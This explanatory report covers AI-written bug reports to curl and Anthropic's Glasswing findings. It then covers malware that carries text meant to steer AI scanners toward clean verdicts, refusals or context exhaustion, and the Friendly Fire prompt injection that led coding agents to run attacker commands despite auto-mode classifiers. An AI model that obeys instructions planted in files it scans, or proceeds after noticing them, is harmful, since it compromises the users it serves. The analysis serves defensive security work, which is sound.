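A bug bounty pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The curl project started one in April 2019 with HackerOne, a company that runs such programs, and ended it on January 31, 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, described the decision in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) as an attempt to reduce "the terror reporting". Many of the reports were "slop", AI-written descriptions of vulnerabilities that did not exist. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* mentions seven submissions within 16 hours.

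Stenberg had tried milder measures first. According to the Linux news site LWN, a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. Refusing all AI-assisted reports would have meant losing useful ones. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a news report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

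A model can write a report in minutes, but maintainers then have to work out what the report claims and whether it is true. If it has no reproducer, a script or program that triggers the problem, they have to write one themselves. They may also have to defend their decision after closing the case. In December 2025, curl fixed a bug that somebody had reported as a vulnerability, but decided it wasn't one because the conditions for an attack were too unlikely. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Stenberg describes giving MITRE practically the same explanation in February, May and June before it agreed with curl. It isn't clear whether AI was involved in that report, but any weak report can cause the same work.

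### Better reports, and more of them

In March 2026, curl began accepting reports through HackerOne again, without the bounty. The false reports had largely stopped. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of a post by Stenberg, curl confirmed 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities. About another 43% of reports that year described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities, so more than half identified something worth fixing. In October, Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) looked back on several months and hundreds of reports, all of which had involved AI to some extent.

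It is hard to tell why the slop stopped, because the bounty ended at about the same time as models were improving quickly. Ending the bounty removed the reward for a lucky guess. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) credits the models, and notes that their success rate on one test of finding vulnerabilities rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

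The number of reports kept growing without the bounty. In May, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that they were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, or more than one a day. In a weekly email on October 24, Stenberg described about 10 a day. If each took an hour to assess, assessment alone would take 70 hours a week, nearly two full-time jobs.

The maintainers took all of July off from vulnerability reports. They used the time for work they had neglected, and Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The flow of reports fell only briefly. The October 14 release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, and in an email two days later Stenberg mentioned 55 separate patches to apply those and earlier fixes to three older versions.

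One of those vulnerabilities was only the third since 2021 that curl had rated high or critical. An Anthropic researcher submitted it on September 15 in an AI-assisted report, which curl would have missed if it had stopped reading such reports. Curl's security team confirmed the vulnerability within hours and brought the release forward by two weeks.

### 45 findings in one email

Because of that report, curl joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), participants receive the model's reports without human review, and the service is meant for projects that already keep up with serious reports. On November 5, curl received an email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts on the 45.

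| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner's precision was therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if all real bugs do. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

The scanner rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity and one as medium, so it overstated the severity only slightly. The dispute was almost entirely about which flaws are serious enough to count as low-severity vulnerabilities. During 2026, curl had been raising that threshold because AI models kept finding odd combinations of options that cause problems but that nobody is likely to use. The same reports would probably have produced more confirmed vulnerabilities a year earlier.

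An earlier scan of curl, run in the spring with Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, was less accurate than the autumn scan. According to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), it reported five vulnerabilities, of which one was real, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. The autumn scan was wrong on four out of 45, though five is a very small sample to compare with.

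By December 5, OSS Scanner had sent another 25 findings, all low severity. Stenberg wrote in an email that day that the maintainers had put them aside until after the next release, for which they already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce.

### Project Glasswing's own figures

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. It gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, mostly to search their own software for vulnerabilities, while Anthropic scanned open-source projects itself. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical.

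Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the findings rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. High precision is easier to reach here than in malware scanning because vulnerabilities are much more common than malware.

Review became the bottleneck. In October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000 in six months. At that pace, the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years. By November 2, the total had grown to 37,966. OSS Scanner avoids this bottleneck by leaving the review to maintainers who volunteer for it, whereas npm can hold a doubtful package until its own staff have looked at it.

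By November, Anthropic's "true positive rate" for reviewed findings had risen to 94.2%. The ledger's glossary (Anthropic, 2026) defines this as the share that the outside firms confirmed as real, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. The rate measures how often the model was right, but maintainers still have to deal with duplicates of correct reports.

### Reported but not fixed

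Anthropic tracks its findings in a public ledger. It keeps the details secret until maintainers have had time to make a fix, but publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can verify it later. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, critically reviews the ledger. Poireault (2026) reported the review's figures for Infosecurity Magazine in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

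| Status on November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total in the ledger | 7,349 |

Only 5,083 of the 37,966 findings had reached a maintainer, and maintainers had fixed 217 of those, or about 4%, at least on record. Garrity calls 217 fixes "a staggering failure" by comparing them with all 37,966 findings, which gives a rate of 0.6%.

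The 4,866 reports without a fix are not necessarily false positives. A maintainer may have confirmed a flaw and be working on it, may consider it too minor to hurry, or may not have opened the email. Many of the reports were probably recent, since the ledger listed only 2,096 reported flaws in early September. Anthropic normally allows 90 days before it publishes details.

Some of the 4,866 may still be false. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them, and it isn't clear how many of these are in the ledger. Reviewers reject 5.8% of reports. If the same share of the unverified reports were wrong, maintainers would have received about 290 false reports.

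The figure of 217 also undercounts repairs. VulnCheck itself found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger. In September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings while the ledger listed 202. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits vulnerabilities that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

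Duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. The glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. Garrity also seems to have misread this figure, because he takes the duplicates as evidence that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic had not yet reported them. Anthropic explains that many of the duplicates had already gone to maintainers, who therefore received the same flaw from Anthropic more than once.

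Garrity's criticism of the severity ratings is better supported. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. An exaggerated rating can put a less serious flaw ahead of a more serious one in a maintainer's queue.

### Three kinds of flood

Before the bounty ended, curl's main problem was false reports. Greater accuracy had largely solved this by late 2026. If OSS Scanner had made no mistakes in November, curl would have received 41 findings instead of 45.

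Most of those 41 were correct but trivial, so a more accurate scanner would still report them. A model that was better at judging what an attacker could do in practice would label fewer of them as vulnerabilities, but that is a different skill from finding bugs, and Stenberg notes that human reporters are bad at it too. The label matters because a confirmed vulnerability needs a CVE, a security advisory and patches for older versions, and security teams around the world then have to react. Stenberg estimates that curl has around thirty billion installations.

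Glasswing's most serious findings have created a different problem, a backlog of flaws waiting to be fixed. By May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Greater accuracy could make the backlog worse, since reviewers would discard fewer findings and send more to maintainers.

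Anthropic's findings are a small part of all newly published vulnerabilities. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by November 9, or about 300 a day.

Attackers may use very few of these vulnerabilities. Of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of two that have been exploited, or about 0.5%. If other vulnerabilities are similar, anyone deciding what to repair first faces another base-rate problem, in which every alarm is true but few matter. VulnCheck treats the low figure as evidence against Anthropic's warnings about the danger, but the flaws are recent, and the purpose of finding them was to prevent attacks.

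### Working proofs and suggested patches

A working reproducer is a good defence against false reports, because maintainers can run it to check whether the bug occurs. Preparing one used to be among the hardest parts of reporting a bug, but Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two". All 45 findings from OSS Scanner came with reproducers, which may be one reason so few were wrong. But a reproducer can't show that a bug matters, because it can trigger the bug through a sequence of commands that no real application would use.

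A suggested patch helps with the slower part of the work, and Stenberg asks reporters for one even if it is imperfect. Some of OSS Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often people had to read a very long report and write the fix themselves. The completely wrong finding was dangerous because its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Eleven of the reported bugs were still open by November 18, so the maintainers had dealt with about 30 in two weeks.

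AI models do worse at repairing harder flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities under various conditions. Few patches closed every known way to attack the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Many closed only some of the routes or passed the tests without removing the cause. These results come from six difficult cases and may not apply to simple bugs. A partial fix can also create more work. Stenberg has noticed that researchers use AI to search curl's fixes for omissions as soon as the project announces them.

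### Duplicates, labels and public handling

Senders can remove duplicates with less work than maintainers can, at least among their own findings. Anthropic made its correction in November, after many of the repeated reports had gone out. Reporting quickly also helps. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Trivial findings can be much easier to handle when they are labeled honestly. The security company Aisle sent curl 160 issues it had found while looking for vulnerabilities, many with patches, and described them as ordinary bugs. Stenberg wrote in an email on September 25 that the maintainers agreed most were genuine and were choosing which to fix, in whatever order they liked and with no deadline. OSS Scanner's 36 ordinary bugs could have been reported the same way.

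Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that volunteers can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read the reports too, which gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw before a fixed version is released. Stenberg accepts this risk for less serious flaws. By late November, volunteers were submitting fixes for issues, and a record of more than 200 people had contributed code to curl that year. But their contributions also need review. Many are partly AI-written, and curl had already limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

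### Paying for maintainers' time

Anthropic promised $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security when it launched Glasswing, according to *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site 量子位. The credits pay for computing rather than people's work. If the whole $4 million went to handling the 5,083 reported flaws, it would come to about $790 for each. That might cover a simple fix, but a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project, to help maintainers process reports.

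There is some evidence that paid staff speed up patching. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of this speed to the companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough, because the companies' flaws may have been easier to fix and the companies did not have to coordinate with an outside reporter.

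Users of open-source software have shown less interest in paying. During the July break, curl kept supporting its paying customers, which gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, will stop working on it in April 2027. Stenberg does not link their departure to AI-written reports. He thinks a new team is unlikely to appear by then, so curl may have to drop support for the library.

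## Malware that carries text written for the AI scanner

Some malware contains text that does nothing when the program runs and is there only to influence a language model that reads the code. Security companies have found such text in scripts from January 2025 onward, in packages on npm and PyPI, and in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The text is meant to make the model judge the code clean, trigger a safety refusal, or use up the amount of text the model can read.

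### Why a file can influence its own verdict

An AI scanner gives its model a task, such as deciding whether a file is malicious, and the file itself as one stream of text. The scanner can mark where the file begins and ends, and developers train models to respect these marks, but nothing forces a model to ignore an instruction inside the file. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, explains that a model may treat a sentence in the file as an instruction if it doesn't strictly separate the analyst's question from the file's contents.

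Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, compares this weakness to SQL injection, in which a database runs data as a command. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equally strict way to separate the two.

Older ways of hindering analysis, such as encrypting a program, interfere with the tools that take it apart. Text written for a model interferes with a later step, when the scanner gives the model what those tools extracted. Attackers would have little reason to include such text unless they expected an AI system to read their code.

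### Attempts to win a clean verdict

Fetterman works for Talos, Cisco's security research group. Talos collects this kind of malware with CAIRN, a toolkit for finding and classifying malware that involves AI. It released CAIRN along with Fetterman (2026), in *Introducing CAIRN*. The oldest example in the collection is FRUITSHELL, a simple script from January 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer and contains text meant to convince an AI scanner that the script is harmless.

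Over the next 15 months, Talos found exactly the same text in nine other scripts by at least four different authors or groups. None of the scripts was a version of FRUITSHELL, so people were copying the text on its own. Some of the scripts were basic, while others belonged to an advanced collection. Copying the text takes almost no effort, so its spread is weak evidence that it works.

FRUITSHELL may not have started as a criminal tool. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, but Fetterman cites a report by Google's threat researchers that it was in active use. Both accounts can be right, since criminals often use tools written for testers.

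Another early sample also looks like an experiment. In June 2025, someone anonymously uploaded it from the Netherlands to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many security products. The Tech Panda reports that the code seemed incomplete and that it contained text meant to make an AI model call the file harmless.

Koi Security found text in version 1.2.1 of the npm package eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 that was meant to persuade AI scanners that the code was legitimate. The package imitated the name of a popular tool for checking code but had no useful function. When a developer installed it, it sent the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to the attacker.

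Conventional detection had already worked on this package. OpenSSF's automated analysis identified version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024, the same month the attacker uploaded the package. But npm did not remove it, and the attacker kept publishing new versions. Vulnerability databases listed only the old version, so anyone who checked version 1.2.1 against them got no warning. When The Hacker News (2025) covered the case in December 2025, the package was still available and had 18,988 downloads. Automated systems also download packages, so that figure is not a count of victims.

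Koi does not know whether the text ever fooled a scanner. The package could have survived for almost two years without it, since nobody acted on the original detection. But Koi trains its own scanner to look for attempts to manipulate AI tools, and this one led its researchers to the stolen data and the package's history.

It may be easier to get malware judged clean than to cause a false alarm, since models in Liu and Gao's study questioned warnings more often than assurances. But those assurances appeared to come from a security tool, so a model might question similar claims more often if they were in a stranger's code.

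### Attempts to provoke a refusal

In June 2026, researchers reported malware designed to keep an AI scanner from reaching any verdict. It belonged to the Shai-Hulud family of worms, which steal developers' credentials and use them to infect more packages. JFrog, which sells tools for managing and securing software packages, found that one sample contained text designed to trigger a model's safety refusal. Its malicious code was typical of the family.

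Hades, a branch of the same malware family, spread on PyPI and made similar attempts. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that Socket first found 37 malicious files across 19 packages, many of them for bioinformatics. SecurityWeek reports that a second wave on June 8 reached more packages, including some for machine learning and AI agents.

Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reported 23 more package versions in the second wave, bringing the wider campaign's total to 471 (411 on npm and 60 on PyPI). The total covers package versions whether or not they contained text for AI scanners. At least one variant lacked the main malicious file, where Socket had found that text.

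Socket thought the text could make the model refuse, confuse it, or lead it to a verdict before it reached the malicious code. In the same campaign, StepSecurity, which protects automated build systems, found text meant to get a clean verdict. The three aims therefore distinguish attempts rather than groups of attackers.

ESET's *GuardBreaker*, published in September 2026, describes an attempt outside the package registries. Early in an attack on a target in Ukraine, the Russia-aligned hacking group UAC-0099 used a script containing text meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue. ESET named this technique GuardBreaker. The script downloaded and installed MATCHBOIL, a program unique to this group that brings in further malware.

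ESET infers that the group expected the target's defenses to include an AI system. In other recent attacks, the group's malware had checked whether well-known analysis programs were running. The text for a model was a small addition to these checks, so its presence does not show that the group had tested it or thought it reliable.

### Attempts to exhaust the model's reading capacity

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A scanner has to shorten, split or skip any file that exceeds this limit. ESET cites Socket's report of an npm package designed to fill the context window so that the model could not practically analyze the malicious script. A short summary by Socket describes the package as a test of AI malware scanners and indicates that it was also meant to provoke a refusal.

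Large files cause this problem even when nobody intends it. CASHEWS and Datadog's package outlines helped models handle such files, but neither study tested files that an attacker had enlarged to defeat the scanner.

A scanner can at least record how much of each file the model read. If the model read only half, "nothing found" applies only to that half, and the package still needs another check. An unusually large file can also be a warning sign, since most of the malicious packages SafeDep examined were small. This sign is weak because many legitimate packages are large too.

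### How often the text worked

Talos has the broadest measurements. It studied 84 distinct samples from January 2025 through July 2026 and sorted them into four families. In its tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favor in about 35% of runs. Fetterman concludes that such text is easy to add but works inconsistently.

Only the best techniques reached 35%, and even for them the figure may be slightly too high, because picking the highest of several measured rates favors techniques that did well partly by chance. The figure also doesn't measure what share of such malware gets past scanners in use, which depends on the model, its instructions and safety filter, and any other checks the scanner runs.

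Even so, 35% would matter to a scanner that relied on one model. If the model normally caught 95% of malware and the text reversed 35% of those detections, it would catch about 62% of malware containing the text. Running the same model several times would help less than it seems, because text that steers one run is more likely to steer the next.

JFrog's test was much smaller but shows more clearly what happened. Cohen gave one Shai-Hulud sample to several models in the usual settings: a chatbot, an API, a coding agent and a local machine.

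| Model | Result in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude | Refusal in every setting tested |
| Gemini through its API | Refusal |
| Gemini in its chatbot | Identified the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | Identified the malware and the text aimed at the model |

Gemini's two results suggest that skill alone does not explain the difference. Cohen attributes the refusals to guardrails, separate safety layers that monitor a model's input and output. In the blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text, before the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal. A model better at recognizing malware would not have helped if the same guardrail had cut it off.

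Testing one file can't establish how often each model refuses. Cohen also warns that the results reflect particular settings at the time and will change as companies adjust their guardrails. To know how its own scanner behaves, a company therefore has to repeat such tests after every change of model or safety filter, even if its own code stays the same.

Public cases are also a biased sample, because they include only attempts that somebody noticed. An attempt that fooled every scanner would be missing from the record until a person or a conventional tool found the malware. Conversely, text aimed at a model attracts researchers' attention, so they may report malware they would otherwise consider too ordinary to write about.

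### When no answer counts as "nothing found"

If an automated scanner looks only for a report of malware and treats the lack of one as a pass, a safety refusal lets the package through. An attacker can therefore get malware past the scanner by triggering a refusal, without getting the model to classify the package as safe. In a chatbot, a refusal is usually harmless because the user can see that there was no answer.

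The damage from a refusal depends on how the system handles it. Suppose a scanner normally catches 95% of malware, but 10% of malware carries text that always makes the scanner refuse. If the system treats refusals as passes, recall falls to 85.5%. If it instead sends the refused packages to a conventional scanner that catches 90% of them, recall is 94.5%.

Blocking every package that causes a refusal would also stop the malware, but it would create false alarms. Security tools contain code that looks dangerous, and some bioinformatics packages cover subjects that a safety filter might treat as sensitive. If 1% of npm's 30,000 daily releases caused refusals, the registry would block about 300 a day, nearly all of them harmless. A registry could instead hold these releases for another check, as npm already does with doubtful packages.

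The second check need not take long. GuardDog could process 300 packages in about 15 minutes at the speed it reached in the benchmark by Guo and colleagues. A different language model could also help, since several models in JFrog's test identified the malware that others refused to discuss. But a second model may have a similar guardrail, so the system still needs a rule for packages that both models refuse to analyze.

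The same rule should cover scans that time out or fail for technical reasons. QASecClaw could keep the earlier alarms when its model failed, but a malware scanner is often the first check, with no earlier alarms to keep, so it has to record "not scanned" as a separate result.

### Treating the file as evidence

Cohen and Fetterman both recommend treating text in a suspect file as evidence about the file and never as an instruction. To do this, the scanner marks where the file begins and ends and instructs the model to treat everything in between as material to examine. The model should check any claim that the file is safe against the code, or disregard it.

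Labeling the scanned content as untrusted may prevent some false clean verdicts, but this depends on the model following the scanner's instructions more reliably than the attacker's. The label is also unlikely to stop a separate guardrail from reacting to the content. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found that instructions to the model did little to help AI vulnerability detectors against comments that adapted to the defense. Isolating the code analysis and removing comments helped more, though the benefit of isolation varied by detector.

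Removing text could lead a scanner to flag more harmless packages, because honest authors also use text to explain unusual code, as in npm's DISCLOSURE files. But a scanner that believed every explanation would be easy to mislead. A scanner could first judge the code without the explanation, then check whether the explanation accounts for what it found.

The model should also have as few permissions as possible. An attacker who takes over an agent with access to a computer can do much more harm than one whose text misleads a model that can only return a verdict.

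### Keeping detection that can't read instructions

Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes Socket's judgment that the text in the Hades packages did not bypass static detection. Pattern rules, program structure analysis and behavior checks still worked. Socket considered the text a danger mainly to weak systems that rely on a language model for the first decision.

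JFrog's sample supports this. Cohen lists several warning signs that could be detected without AI, including an install script in a package that supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run anything. SecurityWeek reports that in the second Hades wave, PyPI received releases that had no counterpart in the projects' public source code on GitHub, a mismatch that an ordinary program can also detect without AI.

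How a company combines these tools with its AI scanner matters a lot. Suppose the AI scanner catches 95% of malware, a rule-based scanner catches 90%, and their misses are independent. Suppose also that text written for the AI scanner reverses 35% of its detections but doesn't affect the rule-based scanner.

| How the system decides | Recall without the text | Recall on malware with the text |
|---|---|---|
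| The AI scanner alone | 95% | about 62% |
| Flag only if both scanners flag | about 86% | about 56% |
| Flag if either scanner flags | 99.5% | about 96% |

Requiring a rule-based scanner and a model to agree before flagging code reduces false alarms, but malware that misleads the model can then get through even when a rule correctly flags it. Two-stage systems like Datadog's carry this risk. Using rules for the first stage would keep text in the malware from misleading that stage, but the text could still mislead the agent that investigates afterward.

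Flagging a package when either scanner flags it keeps recall high but adds their false alarms together. GuardDog had an 8% false-positive rate in the test of *CHASE*. At that rate, npm would get about 2,400 false alarms a day, far too many to hold for human review.

A company could apply the stricter rule only to packages that the model refused to judge, did not finish reading, or that contain text apparently aimed at a model. If 1% of harmless releases fell into this group, GuardDog's 8% false-alarm rate would add about 24 false alarms a day instead of 2,400. The company would have to search for such text independently of the model's verdict, because a model that had accepted a false claim in the text might not report the text.

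### Counting the attempt as suspicious

Fetterman argues that text written for the AI scanner is always detectable because the model has to be able to read it. A scanner can easily find known wording, as in the nine scripts that copied FRUITSHELL's text. To catch new text, it has to recognize what a sentence is meant to do, and it can get that wrong.

Cohen recommends treating an attempt to manipulate the scanner as a sign of malice, whatever the model concludes about the code. Few honest authors have a reason to tell a security scanner what verdict to give. But many legitimate packages now include instructions for language models because they run AI applications or guide coding agents, so a rule that flagged all text addressed to an AI would flag these packages too.

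A package can contain text that is hostile to AI tools without being malware. Security researchers need examples to test their scanners, and a tool that searches for manipulative text may contain samples of it. A reader's comment on Schneier's post mentions an open-source developer who objected to AI tools using a project and added a destructive instruction for them. A scanner might reasonably warn users about such a project without classifying it as a program that steals passwords.

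The base rate determines how much such text should count as evidence of malware. The next table assumes 300 malicious and 30,000 harmless releases a day. It also assumes, for illustration, that 1% of the malicious releases contain text aimed at AI scanners and 0.1% of the harmless ones contain similar text. The last row uses Guo and colleagues' figures for install scripts, which appear in 72% of malicious versions and 2.2% of all packages.

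| Releases | Malicious | Harmless | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 30,000 | about 1% |
| With text aimed at AI | 3 | 30 | about 9% |
| With such text and an install script | about 2.2 | about 0.7 | about 77% |

In this example, the text makes a release about nine times as likely to be malicious, but 10 of every 11 releases that contain it are harmless, so blocking all of them would be a mistake. If similar text appeared in only 0.01% of harmless releases, half of the flagged ones would be malicious. A registry can estimate this rate by having people review a sample of releases that contain the text.

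The text is much more informative alongside other evidence. The last row assumes that harmless packages with such text have install scripts as often as other packages do. That may be wrong for security tools, but the principle still holds. Koi similarly treated the text as a reason to investigate the npm package, and based its conclusion on the stolen data.

Reviewing all 33 releases with the text would take 11 hours a day at 20 minutes each. Reviewing only those that also had an install script would take about an hour, but it would miss malware that runs another way. The releases without an install script could go to a sandbox or another automated check before a person looked at them.

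## Friendly Fire: when the scanning agent is itself the way in

If a scanner is an agent that can run commands, text in a package can get it to run an attacker's commands as well as change its verdict. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf demonstrated this in Friendly Fire, which they published on July 8, 2026, for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. They asked coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to check the security of an untrusted codebase, and text in the codebase led the agents to run an attacker's commands on the user's machine.

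Milanov and Khlaaf tested the attack on Anthropic's Claude Code with three models and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents ran in modes where an automated reviewer, not the user, approves commands. They wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on GPT-5.5 and the other two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes detected something odd about the files but went ahead anyway. The researchers repeated the attack "numerous times" but published no success rate.

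The Hacker News (2026) notes that users had to turn these modes on, that no sandbox was in place, and that nobody had reported criminals using the attack. The researchers stopped once their commands ran and didn't try to spread to other machines. They told both companies, although the finding fell outside their disclosure programs. Neither company answered ITPro's request for comment (*The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*).

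### Worse than not scanning

A user whose scanner misses malware is roughly as exposed as they would have been without it, apart from some false confidence. In Friendly Fire, the scan itself causes the harm, and it can affect someone who would never have installed the package.

Suppose a company considers 1,000 packages, 10 of them malicious, and installs 100, one of them malicious. Without a scanner, it suffers one infection. A scanner that can't run anything and catches 95% of malware cuts the expected number to 0.05. An agent on a developer's machine reads all 1,000 packages, exposing the machine to all 10 malicious ones. If each carried an attack like Friendly Fire that worked one time in ten, the scanning would cause one infection on average, the same as with no scanner.

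If only 1% of the malicious packages carried such an attack, scanning would cause 0.01 infections and would still be well worth doing. The current share is probably closer to this, but attackers can raise it whenever they like. A registry would be more exposed than a company, because its scanner reads every malicious package anyone publishes.

### AI Now's argument

AI Now argues from the demonstration that models can't reliably separate data from instructions and that no change to the model will fix this. It adds that agents that read untrusted data can often take dangerous actions, and that people who must approve each command get tired and stop checking. Its broad conclusion is that organizations should not use such agents in cyber defense, national security or critical infrastructure.

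Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) accepts the point about data and instructions. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

A model that can't perfectly separate data from instructions may still do so most of the time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by the outside firm Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 or two other Claude models in auto mode, which AI Now had attacked. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode, 5.83% succeeded.

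Yet Friendly Fire had worked on Sonnet 5 in auto mode the same month. Trajectory Labs used a slightly later version of Claude Code, so Anthropic may have changed something in between. More likely, the test included no attack like Friendly Fire. It used a fixed set of scenarios, optimized against an older Claude model, and counted outcomes such as data theft and fraud. Even for attacks like those tested, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 4%. This treats the 72 scenarios as the independent trials, since repeating a scenario adds little information.

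AI Now's claim that nobody can repair the model goes further than its evidence. The attack worked on four models from two companies, which shows that the weakness is common and that one newer generation didn't remove it, but not that no future model will. The NCSC is more cautious, writing that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated", according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. The Record quotes its advice to treat them as a residual risk and manage it through careful design and operation. That advice assumes that people will keep using the models, but with fewer powers.

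### Checks outside the model

The companies back up the model with other safeguards. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate classifier that decides whether each risky command may run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the files the agent has read, so text in those files can't influence it directly. A second check looks for prompt injection in the files and warns the agent, so an attack has to get past both to succeed.

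One of the classifier's standard rules blocks running code from outside repositories, but Friendly Fire still got through. Anthropic's August article on auto mode doesn't mention the attack. Anthropic had already reported in March that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request for a security check makes the user's consent harder to judge, because running tests can be a normal part of the job.

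The classifier has two stages, like Datadog's scanner, and makes a similar trade-off. The second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but increased the share of dangerous ones missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. In a later exercise with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, improvements lowered the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

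OpenAI's reviewer did better on synthetic prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data, denying 99.3% of them. But Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that testers found ways to mislead it, and warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. These error rates are also for a filter that attackers can test against in private.

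### Tired approvers

Anthropic's own data support AI Now's doubts about human approval. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in the company's March figures and 97% in August. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

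The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. People caught only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

The testers weren't working on their own machines or projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer would. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. On the other hand, the commands were obviously dangerous, and people would probably do even worse with a command that looked like a routine part of a security check.

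Frequent permission prompts also lead users to remove the protection. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything.

Anthropic and OpenAI agree with AI Now that people approve too readily, but they respond by letting a classifier decide. On August 14, five weeks after Friendly Fire, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Many users are therefore in the mode that AI Now attacked, though they did not choose it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

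### Taking the powers away

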